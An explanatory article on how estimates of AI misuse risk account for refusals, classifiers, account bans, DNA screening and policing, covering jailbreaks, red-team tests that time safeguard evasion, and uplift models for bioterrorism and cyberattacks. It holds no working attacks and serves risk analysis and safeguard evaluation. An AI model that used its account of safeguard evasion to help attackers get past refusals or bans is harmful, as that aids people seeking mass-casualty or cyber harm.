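# Interdiction, detection and safeguard evasion in estimates of AI misuse risk

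## What do safeguard evasion, detection and interdiction mean in a misuse risk estimate?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to break into computer networks or help make a biological weapon. A misuse risk estimate quantifies that harm, usually as the expected dollars of damage or deaths per year, and often also quantifies how much of it a particular AI model adds. AI companies, regulators and outside researchers want these estimates because testing what a model can do does not by itself show how much harm will follow.

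Several barriers can stop an attacker from using a capable model to harm someone. The model may refuse to help, the company that runs it may close the attacker's account, a supplier may turn down an order, or the police may make an arrest. How an analyst accounts for these barriers can double or halve the risk estimate, even when every underlying fact is right.

### The basic equation

Most estimates start from one product:

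expected annual harm = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

Expected harm is the average harm per year over many imagined years. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage is an expected harm of $100 million a year, although no such attack happens in 99 years out of 100. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compute expected harm separately for each route to harm and add up the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, further split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, since AI might draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

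An attempt is a sustained effort by one person or group to cause a given harm, and it counts once however many tries it includes. Analysts disagree about how long the effort must last. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt only when a novice spends more than two weeks on it. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a model of lone attackers from the research organisation GovAI, uses a threshold of roughly a month. A lower threshold includes more half-hearted projects, so the same number of arrests is a smaller share of attempts. An analyst who takes the number of attempts from one source and the share stopped from another therefore has to check that both define an attempt the same way.

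The chance that nobody stops the attacker belongs in the middle term. Security engineers have long written it there. Jaeger, in *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)*, describes an approach from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that defines risk as Pa × (1 − Pe) × C: the likelihood of an attack, times one minus the effectiveness of the protection, times the consequence. In that form every attack that gets past the protection succeeds, which is reasonable for an intruder at a guarded building. Someone trying to make a weapon can also fail with no help from anyone. For misuse it is clearer to split the middle term in two:

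probability of success = probability of succeeding if nobody intervenes × probability that nobody stops the attempt

Suppose there are 50 attempts a year, 5% of them would succeed if nobody intervened, and 40% of those are not stopped. Each attempt then has a 0.05 × 0.40, or 2%, chance of success, which gives an average of one success a year. At $100 million per success, the expected harm is $100 million a year. If better policing cuts the 40% to 20%, the expected harm falls to $50 million a year, even though the attackers are as skilled as before.

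Stopping someone requires noticing them and then acting effectively. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a teaching text on guarding physical sites, multiplies the probability that guards interrupt an intruder by the probability that they then overcome the intruder. The corresponding terms for misuse are detection and interdiction. Detection means that someone able to act notices the misuse or the plot. Interdiction is an outside intervention, such as an arrest or a blocked purchase, that ends or sets back the attempt. If the police notice half of all plots and end 80% of those, they stop 40%, and 60% go ahead.

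### The barriers, in the order an attacker meets them

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) places technical defences against AI-assisted biological attacks at the AI model, at the systems that connect a model to tools and laboratory equipment, and at the purchase of synthetic DNA. These defences, together with the provider's account controls and the police, cover most of what the risk models are meant to represent.

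An attacker who turns to an AI model first meets refusals and classifiers. Providers train their models to decline harmful requests, and they run classifiers, separate programs that check inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats these safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow set of requests, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak turns any question into an input that the model answers as if it had no restrictions. The distinction affects the risk estimate because narrow jailbreaks require repeated effort from the attacker, whereas a universal one takes effort only once and other people can copy it.

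Providers can also monitor accounts and ban users. The hypothetical provider that Clymer and colleagues describe suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to come back under another name. Safeguard evasion means getting harmful help despite these measures, so someone who gets one answer and then loses the account may have got very little of what the project needs.

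Material controls are restrictions or checks on obtaining physical inputs. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intent to releasing the pathogen, and lists export controls and DNA order screening among the outside factors that can change the chance of success at a step. Material controls hardly affect a purely digital attack.

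Law enforcement comes last only by convention. The police can act at any point after preparations begin, so this barrier runs alongside the others.

Companies test their safeguards with a red team, a group of people they engage to attack the safeguards so that the company can measure and repair the weaknesses. Red teams mainly help to estimate how safeguards affect uplift, which is the increase in risk, or in an attacker's chance of success, that access to an AI model brings. An uplift study measures the capability side of this by comparing how people do at a task with and without AI. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a higher chance of success per attack, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack richer or better defended victims. Only the higher chance of success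 belongs in the middle term of the equation. More attacks raise the number of attempts, and richer victims raise the damage.

A refusal differs from an arrest in a way that matters a good deal here, because an attacker who gets no help from the model can carry on without it. Say an attempt has a 1% chance of success without AI and 5% with it, and safeguards let a quarter of attackers through to the model's full help. The average chance is then 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, which comes to 2%. The safeguards have removed three quarters of the uplift and left the original 1% alone. Multiplying the whole 5% by a quarter gives 1.25% instead, and for a perfect safeguard the same mistake gives zero, as if nobody could have attacked anyone before AI existed. (Time wasted on a refusing model might push the true figure slightly below 2%, but that effect needs its own evidence.)

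### Three ways to represent a barrier

The simplest way to represent a barrier in a risk estimate is a pass-through probability, the chance that an attempt gets past it. If a barrier stops 30% of attempts, its pass-through probability is 0.7. This probability applies to the whole attempt, not to each message. A filter that blocks 99% of harmful messages does not have a pass-through probability of 0.01, because an attacker can send more than one message in an attempt.

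A model can also represent a barrier as the time or money an attacker must spend to get past safeguards. If a project takes 60 days and safeguards add 40, an attacker who gives up after 90 days never finishes. Clymer and colleagues' uplift model adds evasion time in this way to the time the work would take anyway. How many attackers the barrier stops then depends on their persistence, meaning how long or how many times they keep trying. An extra 40 days would make little difference to someone prepared to spend two years.

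Surveillance and account monitoring continue for as long as the attempt does, so a detection rate is the natural choice for modeling them. The rate λ is the chance per unit of time that someone detects an attempt still under way, and T is how long the attempt lasts. If we divide T into many short slices of length Δ, the attempt escapes notice in each slice with probability 1 − λΔ. The chance of escaping in every slice is the product of these factors, which approaches exp(−λT) as the slices shrink. The chance of detection is therefore 1 − exp(−λT). If λ is 0.22 a year, a one-year project has a 20% chance of detection and a two-year project has a 36% chance.

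Righetti supports that value of λ with research on lone-actor terrorists, 80% of whom lasted more than a year between their first preparatory act and their arrest. A constant detection rate of 0.22 a year reproduces that figure if arrest follows promptly on detection. The average interval in the same research, 1,900 days, implies 0.19 a year, so a constant rate fits these cases fairly well. The estimate is still rough. It is based only on people who were arrested, which makes the rate look too high for attackers in general. But it may be too low for busy plots, which would presumably attract attention sooner than idle ones, and Righetti points out that it is unclear how much illicit activity these people engaged in before their arrest.

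The three representations can be combined, because exp(−λT) is a pass-through probability and time spent evading safeguards increases T. Losing half a year to safeguards raises the chance of detection for that one-year project from 20% to 28%. An AI model that shortens the project to six months lowers the chance from 20% to 10%, even if it gives no advice about secrecy.

### Why each probability must be conditional

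The probability that an attacker gets past several barriers is the product of the probabilities of passing each one, provided each is calculated only among attempts that passed all the earlier barriers. Anterola and colleagues define the steps of a cyberattack this way, so their product is exact by the chain rule of probability and doesn't require the steps to be independent.

The condition can change the answer a lot. Suppose careful attackers make 20 of 100 attempts and careless attackers make the other 80, and each of two barriers lets through 80% of the careful attempts and 10% of the careless ones. The first barrier lets through 16 careful attempts and 8 careless ones, 24 in all, and the second lets through about 14 of those 24. An analyst who measured each barrier separately on the original 100 attempts would find a pass rate of 24% for both and multiply the two rates to get just under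 6%, less than half the true figure. The true figure is higher because most of the attempts that pass the first barrier are careful ones, which the second barrier is also bad at stopping.

Righetti makes the same point about lone biological attackers. People who could manage the difficult laboratory work are probably more capable or determined than average, so they are more likely than most to get past screening and the police. If laboratory success were mostly luck, the correction would have little or no effect. The correction can also go the other way, because an attacker who carries on after being banned and reported to the police may face much closer scrutiny than someone the authorities don't know about. I expect selection for ability to be the stronger effect in most cases, but there is little direct evidence either way.

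An estimate can use the right formula and still have the wrong inputs. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same step probabilities for every type of attacker and ignore correlation between stages.

Multiplying probabilities also works only for barriers that every attacker must pass. Where there are alternative routes, an attacker needs only one to work. An intruder might get into a network through a deceptive email or a software flaw. If the two routes work independently with chances of 30% and 40%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58%. Multiplying 30% by 40% would give 12%, which is the chance that both work.

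### "Caught" and "gets through"

A 70% chance of catching an attacker means a 30% pass-through probability, and the two are easy to confuse. Righetti estimates that, among people able to do the laboratory work, about 65% of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology and 26% of those with less training would also overcome practical obstacles such as screening and detection. The table of baseline results in the same work gives almost the same figures, 67% and 26%, but labels them as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped".

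In the model, 33,000 doctorate holders could do the laboratory work and 22,000 of them, or two thirds, could also get through, so the figures are success rates. Someone who trusted the label would give doctorate holders a 33% chance of getting through and everyone else 74%, and would conclude that less training makes an attacker more than twice as likely to succeed at this stage.

Wording also affects how large an improvement looks. Halving the share of attempts that get through, from 10% to 5%, looks smaller when it is described as raising the share caught from 90% to 95%.

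### Double counting against historical rates

Analysts usually start with historical data. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI, relying heavily on base rates, which measure how often an event happened in past cases similar enough to be informative. Police and controls on materials were already operating in those years, so a count of completed attacks excludes any attacks they stopped.

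Suppose two attacks were completed in ten years, a rate of 0.2 a year, and police stopped half of the plots that would otherwise have succeeded. An analyst who multiplies 0.2 by a half to account for policing counts policing twice and predicts 0.1 attacks a year, half the actual rate under that same policing. The analyst can instead leave the 0.2 unchanged, or start from the 0.4 plots a year that would have succeeded without policing and halve that. As a general rule, Murray and colleagues guard against this error by avoiding adding a step to a model if it would fail in the same way as an earlier step.

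Damage totals pose the same problem. Anterola and colleagues anchor their cyber model to an estimate of about $500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This figure covers the harm that remains after existing defences and arrests, and it includes what victims spend on defence.

An analyst may still reduce the uplift to account for AI safeguards, because attack records from before capable AI models contain no effect of those safeguards. The analyst may also adjust for a change in an old barrier by multiplying the historical rate by the ratio of the new pass-through probability to the old one. If a new rule on DNA orders lowers the pass-through probability of that control from 0.5 to 0.4, the historical rate of 0.2 a year becomes 0.2 × 0.4/0.5, or 0.16.

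The hardest records to use are lists of incidents that mix completed attacks with failed and foiled ones. Righetti notes that terrorism databases may leave out plots that the police foiled or the plotters abandoned, and that law enforcement may choose not to publicise a case. For the poison ricin, the United States has had about eight public incidents this century, or about 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true rate of people intending to use it is above 10 a year. An analyst who treats 0.3 as the rate of attempts and then subtracts a share for policing would remove many foiled plots twice. If the specialists are right and the analyst starts from 10, the calculation should include every barrier, because the 10 include people the police stopped and people who gave up.

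## How do risk models treat being stopped as a single probability?

Terrorism analysts were multiplying chains of probabilities long before AI misuse became a concern. Most of their models include the chance of being stopped by police in a broader probability of success instead of giving it a separate term, and models of AI misuse mostly do the same. Two estimates of nuclear terrorism show how much disagreement this allows.

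### Two estimates of nuclear terrorism

Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, supposes that two terrorist groups have some chance of carrying out a nuclear attack. Each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to acquire a bomb or the material for one, which gives 0.6 attempts a year. A group can try theft by outsiders, theft with the help of insiders, the black market or a friendly state. For each route, Bunn multiplies the chance that a group picks it by the chance that it works. For insider theft both are 30%, which gives 0.09. The sum for outsiders, insiders, the black market and a friendly state, in that order, is:

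0.04 + 0.09 + 0.06 + 0.01 = 0.20

A group that has the material then has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance of success per attempt is 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 5.6%. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of a successful attack is 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years. Bunn offers the inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own.

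John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks officials greatly exaggerate the danger, divides the task much more finely. His article *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists 20 barriers between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion, from corrupting insiders to smuggling the finished bomb into the target country. If the group has a 50% chance of overcoming each barrier, which Mueller considers very generous, it succeeds less than once in a million attempts. If the chance is one in three, it succeeds less than once in three billion.

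Bunn's 5.6% is almost 60,000 times as high as the higher of Mueller's two results. Yet 20 barriers would also produce 5.6% if the group had an 87% chance at each. The dispute is therefore over whether a typical barrier lets through 50% or 87% of the groups that reach it, and nobody has data that could settle this. Mueller's 50% may well overstate the group's chance at many of the barriers taken alone. It is harder to defend for the fifteenth barrier in a row, because a group that has already bribed insiders, crossed borders and recruited engineers without anyone noticing is probably unusually good at this. Bunn's short chain could instead overstate the group's chance, because the 40% for building a bomb covers months of difficult work by many people, and some of that work is easy to forget when choosing one number for all of it.

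The historical record doesn't help much either. Bunn counts three to six known attempts to acquire a weapon or material over fifteen years. Even if there were six, each with a 5.6% chance of success, the chance that all would fail was 71%.

Neither chain separates being stopped from failing without intervention. Mueller's barriers include guards and suspicious border officials, but also the difficulty of machining uranium. Bunn accounts for policing by changing the other terms, using the example of a counterterrorism policy that eliminates 20% of the groups and cuts the remaining groups' chance of success by 40%. Bunn calculates that this lowers the ten-year probability from 29% to 9.4%, but the calculation applies the 40% cut to the yearly probability of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. Correcting this gives a chance per attempt of 0.056 × 0.6, or about 3.4%, and with 0.48 attempts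 a year, the ten-year probability is about 15%. The policy therefore roughly halves the risk, rather than reducing it by a factor of three as Bunn's figures imply.

### Attackers who choose and adapt

Some critics object to the whole approach. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear reactors, where a valve fails at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. The US Department of Homeland Security used similar methods for its bioterrorism risk assessment and assigned probabilities to the terrorists' own decisions. A committee of the US National Academies criticised this in a 2008 review. It argued that terrorists are intelligent adversaries who observe defences and choose what suits their aims, so a model should represent how they decide.

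Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, go further and call the traditional method unjustified in general for terrorism. Terrorists can research several kinds of attack before they commit to one, so they may act on quite different probabilities from those in the defender's model.

Suppose a building has two doors, each unlocked on half of all nights, independently of the other. A burglar who picks a door at random gets in half the time, but one who finds out beforehand which doors are unlocked gets in 75% of the time. A defender who knows how often each door is unlocked but assumes the burglar picks at random will underestimate the informed burglar's chances by a third.

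The effect also appears in Bunn's model. Insider theft is the most likely of the four routes to succeed, but the groups choose it only 30% of the time. If both groups always chose it, the ten-year probability would rise from 29% to 41% with every barrier unchanged. Bunn recognises that terrorists will pick the route they think most likely to work, and that they may respond to better security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons.

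Adaptation can also lower the risk. Bunn considers security upgrades that halve the success rate of theft and cut the success rate of black-market purchases by 40%, and assumes that the worse odds deter a fifth of attempts. The ten-year probability then falls to 14%, compared with 17% if no attempts were deterred.

The risk analyst Barry Ezell and colleagues argued in 2010 that probabilistic methods have a place, though they thought no single method was sufficient in so new a field. They proposed that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Ezell also complained that Brown and Cox had only repackaged limitations that he and his colleagues had already described. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that he had refuted none of their technical points. They argued that consulting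 intelligence analysts can be worse than useless when the attacker knows something the analysts don't.

Brown and Cox are right that a probability cannot stand in for information the analyst lacks. Analysts can still use a pass-through probability if they treat it as an average over the attackers and defences of a particular period, and estimate it again when either changes. This average is more reliable for lone attackers who know little about the defences they face than for well-organised groups that can study a barrier and wait.

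### Operational success in the GovAI model

Lone attackers are the subject of Righetti's GovAI model, which covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money for the equipment. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody interfering. O, the operational success rate, is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory. R is the chance per year that such a person would try. Righetti estimates these four factors for each of three types of people, with 90% intervals in brackets.

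| Factor | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the means | 150,000 [40,000–400,000] | 20 million [10–40 million] | 200 million [100–400 million] |
| L: could make the virus | 20% [5–50%] | 1% [0.1–4%] | 0.05% [0.005–0.2%] |
| O: would get past the practical obstacles | 65% [40–100%] | 26% [10–70%] | 26% [10–70%] |
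| R: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 [0.03–3] | 0.03 [0.003–0.3] | 0.01 [0.003–0.3] |

E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, which Righetti puts at 20%. D, the average number of deaths in such an epidemic, is 2.5 million. Multiplying A, L, O and R for each type and adding the three results gives a 0.77% yearly chance of a release. Multiplying that by E gives 0.15%, which matches Righetti's estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic.

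O includes every way an attacker could be stopped, along with much else. Righetti lists four obstacles under O and rates the difficulty of each. Obtaining the DNA, which many suppliers screen, is rated medium. Setting up a sterile laboratory is rated low, and avoiding the police and dispersing the virus are both rated low to medium. Only the DNA controls and the police involve someone else stopping the attacker, who could fail at the other two without any intervention.

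In one rough check, Righetti gives each of four obstacles a 30% failure rate, so about 24% of attempts (0.7 to the fourth power) get past all four and 76% fail. Only two of the obstacles involve an intervention by the authorities or suppliers, and on the same assumptions those two would stop 51% of attempts (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The 30% comes from a technique for predicting human error, where it is the failure rate for new and complex tasks, so it is not based on data about DNA suppliers or police forces.

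Righetti combines this check with a forecasting survey and the success rates of past plots and crimes to estimate about 20% for less trained people in general, with a range from 10% to 60%. The model uses the rate for people who could already make the virus, which is expected to be higher, so Righetti raises the 20% to 50% in the text.

The size of this adjustment is a judgement, and the general figure hardly limits it. If 20% of people with a bachelor's degree would get past the practical obstacles and 1% could make the virus, that 1% could lie entirely inside the 20% or entirely outside it. The share of people able to make the virus who would also get past the obstacles could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%. Only evidence about people with laboratory skill could narrow that range.

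Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. For the least trained group, the experts' median range for O was 5.5% to 40%, compared with Righetti's 10% to 70%. Their other estimates were mostly close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had already seen Righetti's estimates in a draft, which probably made their answers more similar.

The model's estimate of operational success is less uncertain than its estimate of how many people would try. Going from the bottom to the top of the operational success range for doctorate holders raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.11% to 0.22%. The range for how many of them would try spans a factor of 100.

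### Several figures for one term

The 50% in Righetti's text does not match the 26% in the table below it, and the summary gives different values again: about 67% for doctorate holders and 33% for both other types, as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". This is the same labelling error as in the table of baseline results, and the model's totals confirm it. The central values imply that about 98,000 people worldwide could make a virus and get past the obstacles if 65%, 26% and 26% are the shares that get through, and about 233,000 if they are the shares caught. Righetti's central estimate is 89,000, which is much closer to the first total.

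Misreading the percentages as the share caught raises the yearly chance of an epidemic only from 0.15% to 0.17%, because fewer doctorate holders and more of everyone else get through. Anyone who checked only the final risk would therefore miss the error. But the misreading halves the share of the risk that comes from doctorate holders, from 76% to 38%.

The gap between 26% and 33% probably comes from mixing medians with averages. A skewed distribution with an interval from 10% to 70% can have a median of 26% and an average above 30%. This would also explain why the table that gives 26% lists 250,000 people with a bachelor's degree who could make the virus and 100,000 of them, or 40%, who could also get through. Righetti uses beta distributions for percentages, and one fitted to that interval has an average of about 38%. Righetti mixes the two measures elsewhere too. The headline figure of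 2,000 deaths a year is a median, whereas 0.15% of 2.5 million is 3,750.

None of this explains the 50% figure, which may be left over from an earlier draft. Using 50% for both less-trained groups would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.19%.

One scenario in the summary table imagines an AI system that helps with both laboratory work and operational planning. The laboratory help raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree who could make the virus from 1% to 11%. With the planning help, novices write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Yet O stays at 67%, 33% and 33%, as if the planning help had no effect.

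Righetti gives the reason in a footnote. When only 1% of a group can make the virus, those people are unusually capable, so the model assigns them a higher chance of overcoming the practical obstacles. When AI raises the share to 11%, most of the newcomers are more ordinary people who should do worse at those obstacles. Righetti assumes that this decline roughly cancels the benefit of the planning help.

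The assumption is a reasonable guess about the direction of each effect, but nobody has measured the size of either. With O at 26% for the less trained groups, the central values give a 1.1% yearly chance of an epidemic in this scenario, close to Righetti's 1.05%. If the newcomers performed like less trained people in general and the planning help were worthless, O would be 20% and the result 0.9%. If the help brought everyone up to 50%, the result would be 2%. The assumption also hides the value of some safeguards. If a provider blocked planning help but not laboratory help, O should fall, but no number in the table would change.

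### Barriers inside the steps of a cyberattack

The nine cyber models of Murray and colleagues, which the non-profit SaferAI developed, give each step of an attack its own probability of success instead of using one or two terms for the whole attack. Each step is a tactic from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts intruders' methods into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access and running malicious code. The attack succeeds only if every step does. The models are Bayesian networks, in which the probability of one event can depend on another, so an analyst can make each step conditional on the one before.

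These models have four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage. Detection is not a separate factor. A defender who notices an intruder and shuts them out lowers the success probability of whichever step the intruder had reached. One of the catalogue's tactics covers staying unnoticed, but defenders can also catch an intruder during any of the others. An arrest that ends a criminal's career would instead reduce the number of attackers or attempts. Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review, so it already reflects a good deal of defensive work and some policing.

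The extra detail shows where AI helps. The results suggest that AI gives attackers more uplift in gaining initial access, running malicious code and causing the final damage than in the other eleven tactics. But each step's probability still combines the attacker's mistakes with the defender's successes. If an attack has five steps with an 80% chance each, it succeeds 33% of the time. Raising one step to 96% lifts that to 39%. The increase is the same whether the AI model prevented a coding error or helped the intruder go unnoticed, although the difference matters to a company deciding whether to spend money on monitoring.

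AI providers' refusals and account bans are not among the four factors either. Murray and colleagues measure AI capability by scores on two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, and ask experts or simulated experts how a given score would change each factor. A provider could ban half of the attackers using its service without affecting either score. Unless the estimators allowed for safeguards themselves, the results describe attackers who get the model's full help. Murray and colleagues criticise current practice because it cannot show how much mitigations reduce risk. Their own models could show this for AI safeguards only if they included a term for the share of attackers who get past the safeguards.

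The human experts, who estimated one of the nine models, disagreed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on probabilities. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which leaves less room to disagree, so the closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean the experts understood the probabilities better. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

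### Which barrier, and for whom

A single pass-through probability is enough to calculate today's risk, but it is little help in predicting what happens if a barrier changes. Suppose 26% of capable attackers get past four barriers. DNA screening might let through 30% of them and each of the other three barriers 95%. Or the police might let through 30%, while screening and the other two barriers let through 95% each. Both combinations multiply to about 26%. If screening then stopped working altogether, the share getting through would rise to 86% in the first case but only 27% in the second.

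The type of attacker matters as much. With Righetti's central values, halving the operational success rate of doctorate holders would cut today's risk by 38%, while halving it for everyone else would cut it by 12%. In the scenario with AI help, the same measures would cut the risk by 10% and 40% respectively, because most of the capable attackers would have less training. A provider or government choosing between the two measures could not learn this from an average over all attackers.

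The average chance of getting past the practical obstacles also changes. Among people who would try and could make the virus, 48% get past them today, weighting each type by how often its members would try. In the AI scenario, 30% do, even though the rate for each type is the same. An analyst who had only the 48% figure and used it for the AI scenario would estimate the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.8% instead of 1.1%.

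## How is the time needed to evade safeguards turned into a risk estimate?

A single pass-through probability does not show how long safeguards delay an attacker. The usual score in safeguard tests, the share of harmful requests that the model answered, does not show this either. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard version of this score counts a success the same whether the tester needed a single query or the whole budget. Of two models with the same score, one could delay an attacker for an afternoon and the other for six months.

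Security engineers call the effort it takes to break a system its work factor. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) describes a tradition in which a weakness matters only relative to the budgets and incentives of realistic attackers. Clymer and colleagues apply the same thinking to novices who misuse an AI assistant. Their uplift model uses the time testers need to get past the safeguards to estimate expected damage per year. They designed it for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The developer in their safety case is hypothetical, so the work provides a method but no measured risk.

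The safety case follows the five steps in the British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence, plan regular retesting, and decide whether all this is sufficient. The uplift model connects the evidence to the decision. Without it, someone has to judge intuitively whether, for example, forty hours of evasion time is enough.

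### What the red team measures

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attacker's project. They keep the set from the people who build the safeguards, who could otherwise tune them to the test. Each member of a red team then tries to get the protected model to fulfil as many requests as possible. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's.

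The result is an evasion cost curve for each tester, showing how many requests the tester had fulfilled after each amount of time spent evading safeguards. The curve's shape matters as well as its height. A tester who fulfils ten requests every week is spending time on each one, whereas a tester who fulfils none for three weeks and then fifty in a day has found a method that can be reused.

Clymer and colleagues want the test to err on the side of making safeguards look weak. The testers are more skilled than a typical novice and earn bonuses for success. They can take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, and lose nothing by submitting a wrong answer. The developer repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours, but a tester who found a jailbreak could finish the whole set before the next repair, while a real attacker could use only a few answers a day. To correct for this, the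 developer also makes repairs after every three fulfilled requests during the test.

Some testers may not evade the safeguards before the test ends. Leaving them out would make evasion look quicker than it is, and so would recording the length of the test as their evasion time. Medical researchers handle the same problem with survival curves, which show the share of patients still alive at each point and allow for those who outlive the study. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses such a curve for the number of strategies a tester tries before the first success. A survival curve can't show what would have happened after the test, so if testers stop after a month, the developer has to extrapolate to attackers who would continue for a year. Clymer and colleagues recognise that this is difficult, and recommend testing continuously while the model is in use.

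### Putting a price on a ban

If the developer banned testers' accounts, testers would have less time to look for jailbreaks and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when a ban would have occurred, and adds a time penalty to their scores. A separate red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to regain access despite the identity checks. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods, which testers cannot try. The developer needs to repeat the red team's test only if the identity checks change.

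Suppose each lost account adds a penalty of seven days. A tester who fulfils 40 requests in ten days, and would have lost two accounts in that time, gets an evasion time of 24 days. With a one-day penalty, the figure would be 12 days. The ban test alone can therefore account for half of the measured barrier.

A time penalty makes it easy to add the effect of bans to the time spent jailbreaking, but it treats every ban as only a delay. It leaves out users who give up on AI after losing an account, and any who are arrested after the provider reports them, so it probably understates the effect of bans. It could also overstate the delay for people willing to break the law, if the experts adjust too little for methods that nobody has tested.

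### From evasion time to risk

The uplift model compares an attacker's chance of success in three situations: with no AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant that answers everything, and with the protected assistant that the developer plans to release. It uses these symbols:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage per successful attempt.
- t is the time an attacker invests in an attempt, and f(t) is the probability density of t across attackers.
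- p_none(t), p_pre(t) and p_post(t) are the chances of success after investing time t with no assistant, the unprotected assistant and the protected assistant.
- r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has had fulfilled.
- Q is the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant.
- E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r requests fulfilled.

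Threat experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t). They estimate p_pre(t) and Q with the help of tests of what the unprotected assistant can do. The red team supplies E(r). The uplift U is then the difference between two risks:

U = R_post − R_none

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Each integral is an average chance of success, weighted by how many attackers invest each length of effort. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage gives the basic equation for expected harm.

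The published equation for R_none contains p_pre instead of p_none, apparently by mistake. Clymer and colleagues define p_none as the chance of success without the assistant but never use it in an equation. As printed, the equation would subtract the risk posed by the unprotected assistant, so any safeguard that slowed attackers down would produce a negative uplift.

The remaining curve, p_post, comes from this equation:

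p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to get r requests fulfilled by the unprotected assistant. The protected assistant adds E(r), the time spent evading safeguards, for a total of r/Q + E(r). The attacker's chance of success is the same once they have the same answers. Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day and has a 1% chance of success after 90 requests, which take 45 days with the unprotected assistant. If evading safeguards takes half a day per request, E(90) is 45 days, so the attacker needs 90 days to reach the same 1% with the protected assistant. Safeguards therefore increase the time needed to reach a given chance of success, but they don't lower the chance the attacker can eventually reach.

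E(r) varies from person to person, so Clymer and colleagues treat it as a random variable. Using its average instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker with the unprotected assistant has a 2% chance of success after three months, 1% after six weeks and 0.5% after one month. If safeguards double the time for everyone, an attacker who spends three months has a 1% chance. Now suppose safeguards add no time for half of attackers and triple it for the rest. The average time still doubles, but half of attackers have a 2% chance and half have a 0.5% chance, so the average chance is 1.25%.

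### A worked example

Take ten attempts a year, with invented chances of success for three levels of persistence. Safeguards double the time everyone needs.

| Time invested | Share of attempts | Success without AI | Success with unprotected model | Success with protected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 12 months | 20% | 2% | 6% | 4% |
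| Expected successes a year | | 0.043 | 0.205 | 0.120 |

The last figure, for example, is 10 × (0.5 × 0.2% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 4%). The unprotected model adds 0.205 − 0.043, or 0.162 successes a year, and the protected one adds 0.077. The safeguards therefore remove about half of the uplift. (The printed equation for R_none would give 0.120 − 0.205, or minus 0.085.)

The attackers who invest a year make a fifth of the attempts but account for two thirds of the remaining successes (0.080 of 0.120). Half of their successes would happen without AI, so they account for a smaller share of the remaining uplift (0.040 of 0.077).

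Safeguards that quadrupled the time needed would remove more than 90% of the total uplift, compared with about half for safeguards that doubled it. Someone who spent twelve months would get only as far as a person using a model without safeguards gets in three, and would have a 2% chance of success, which is no better than working without AI.

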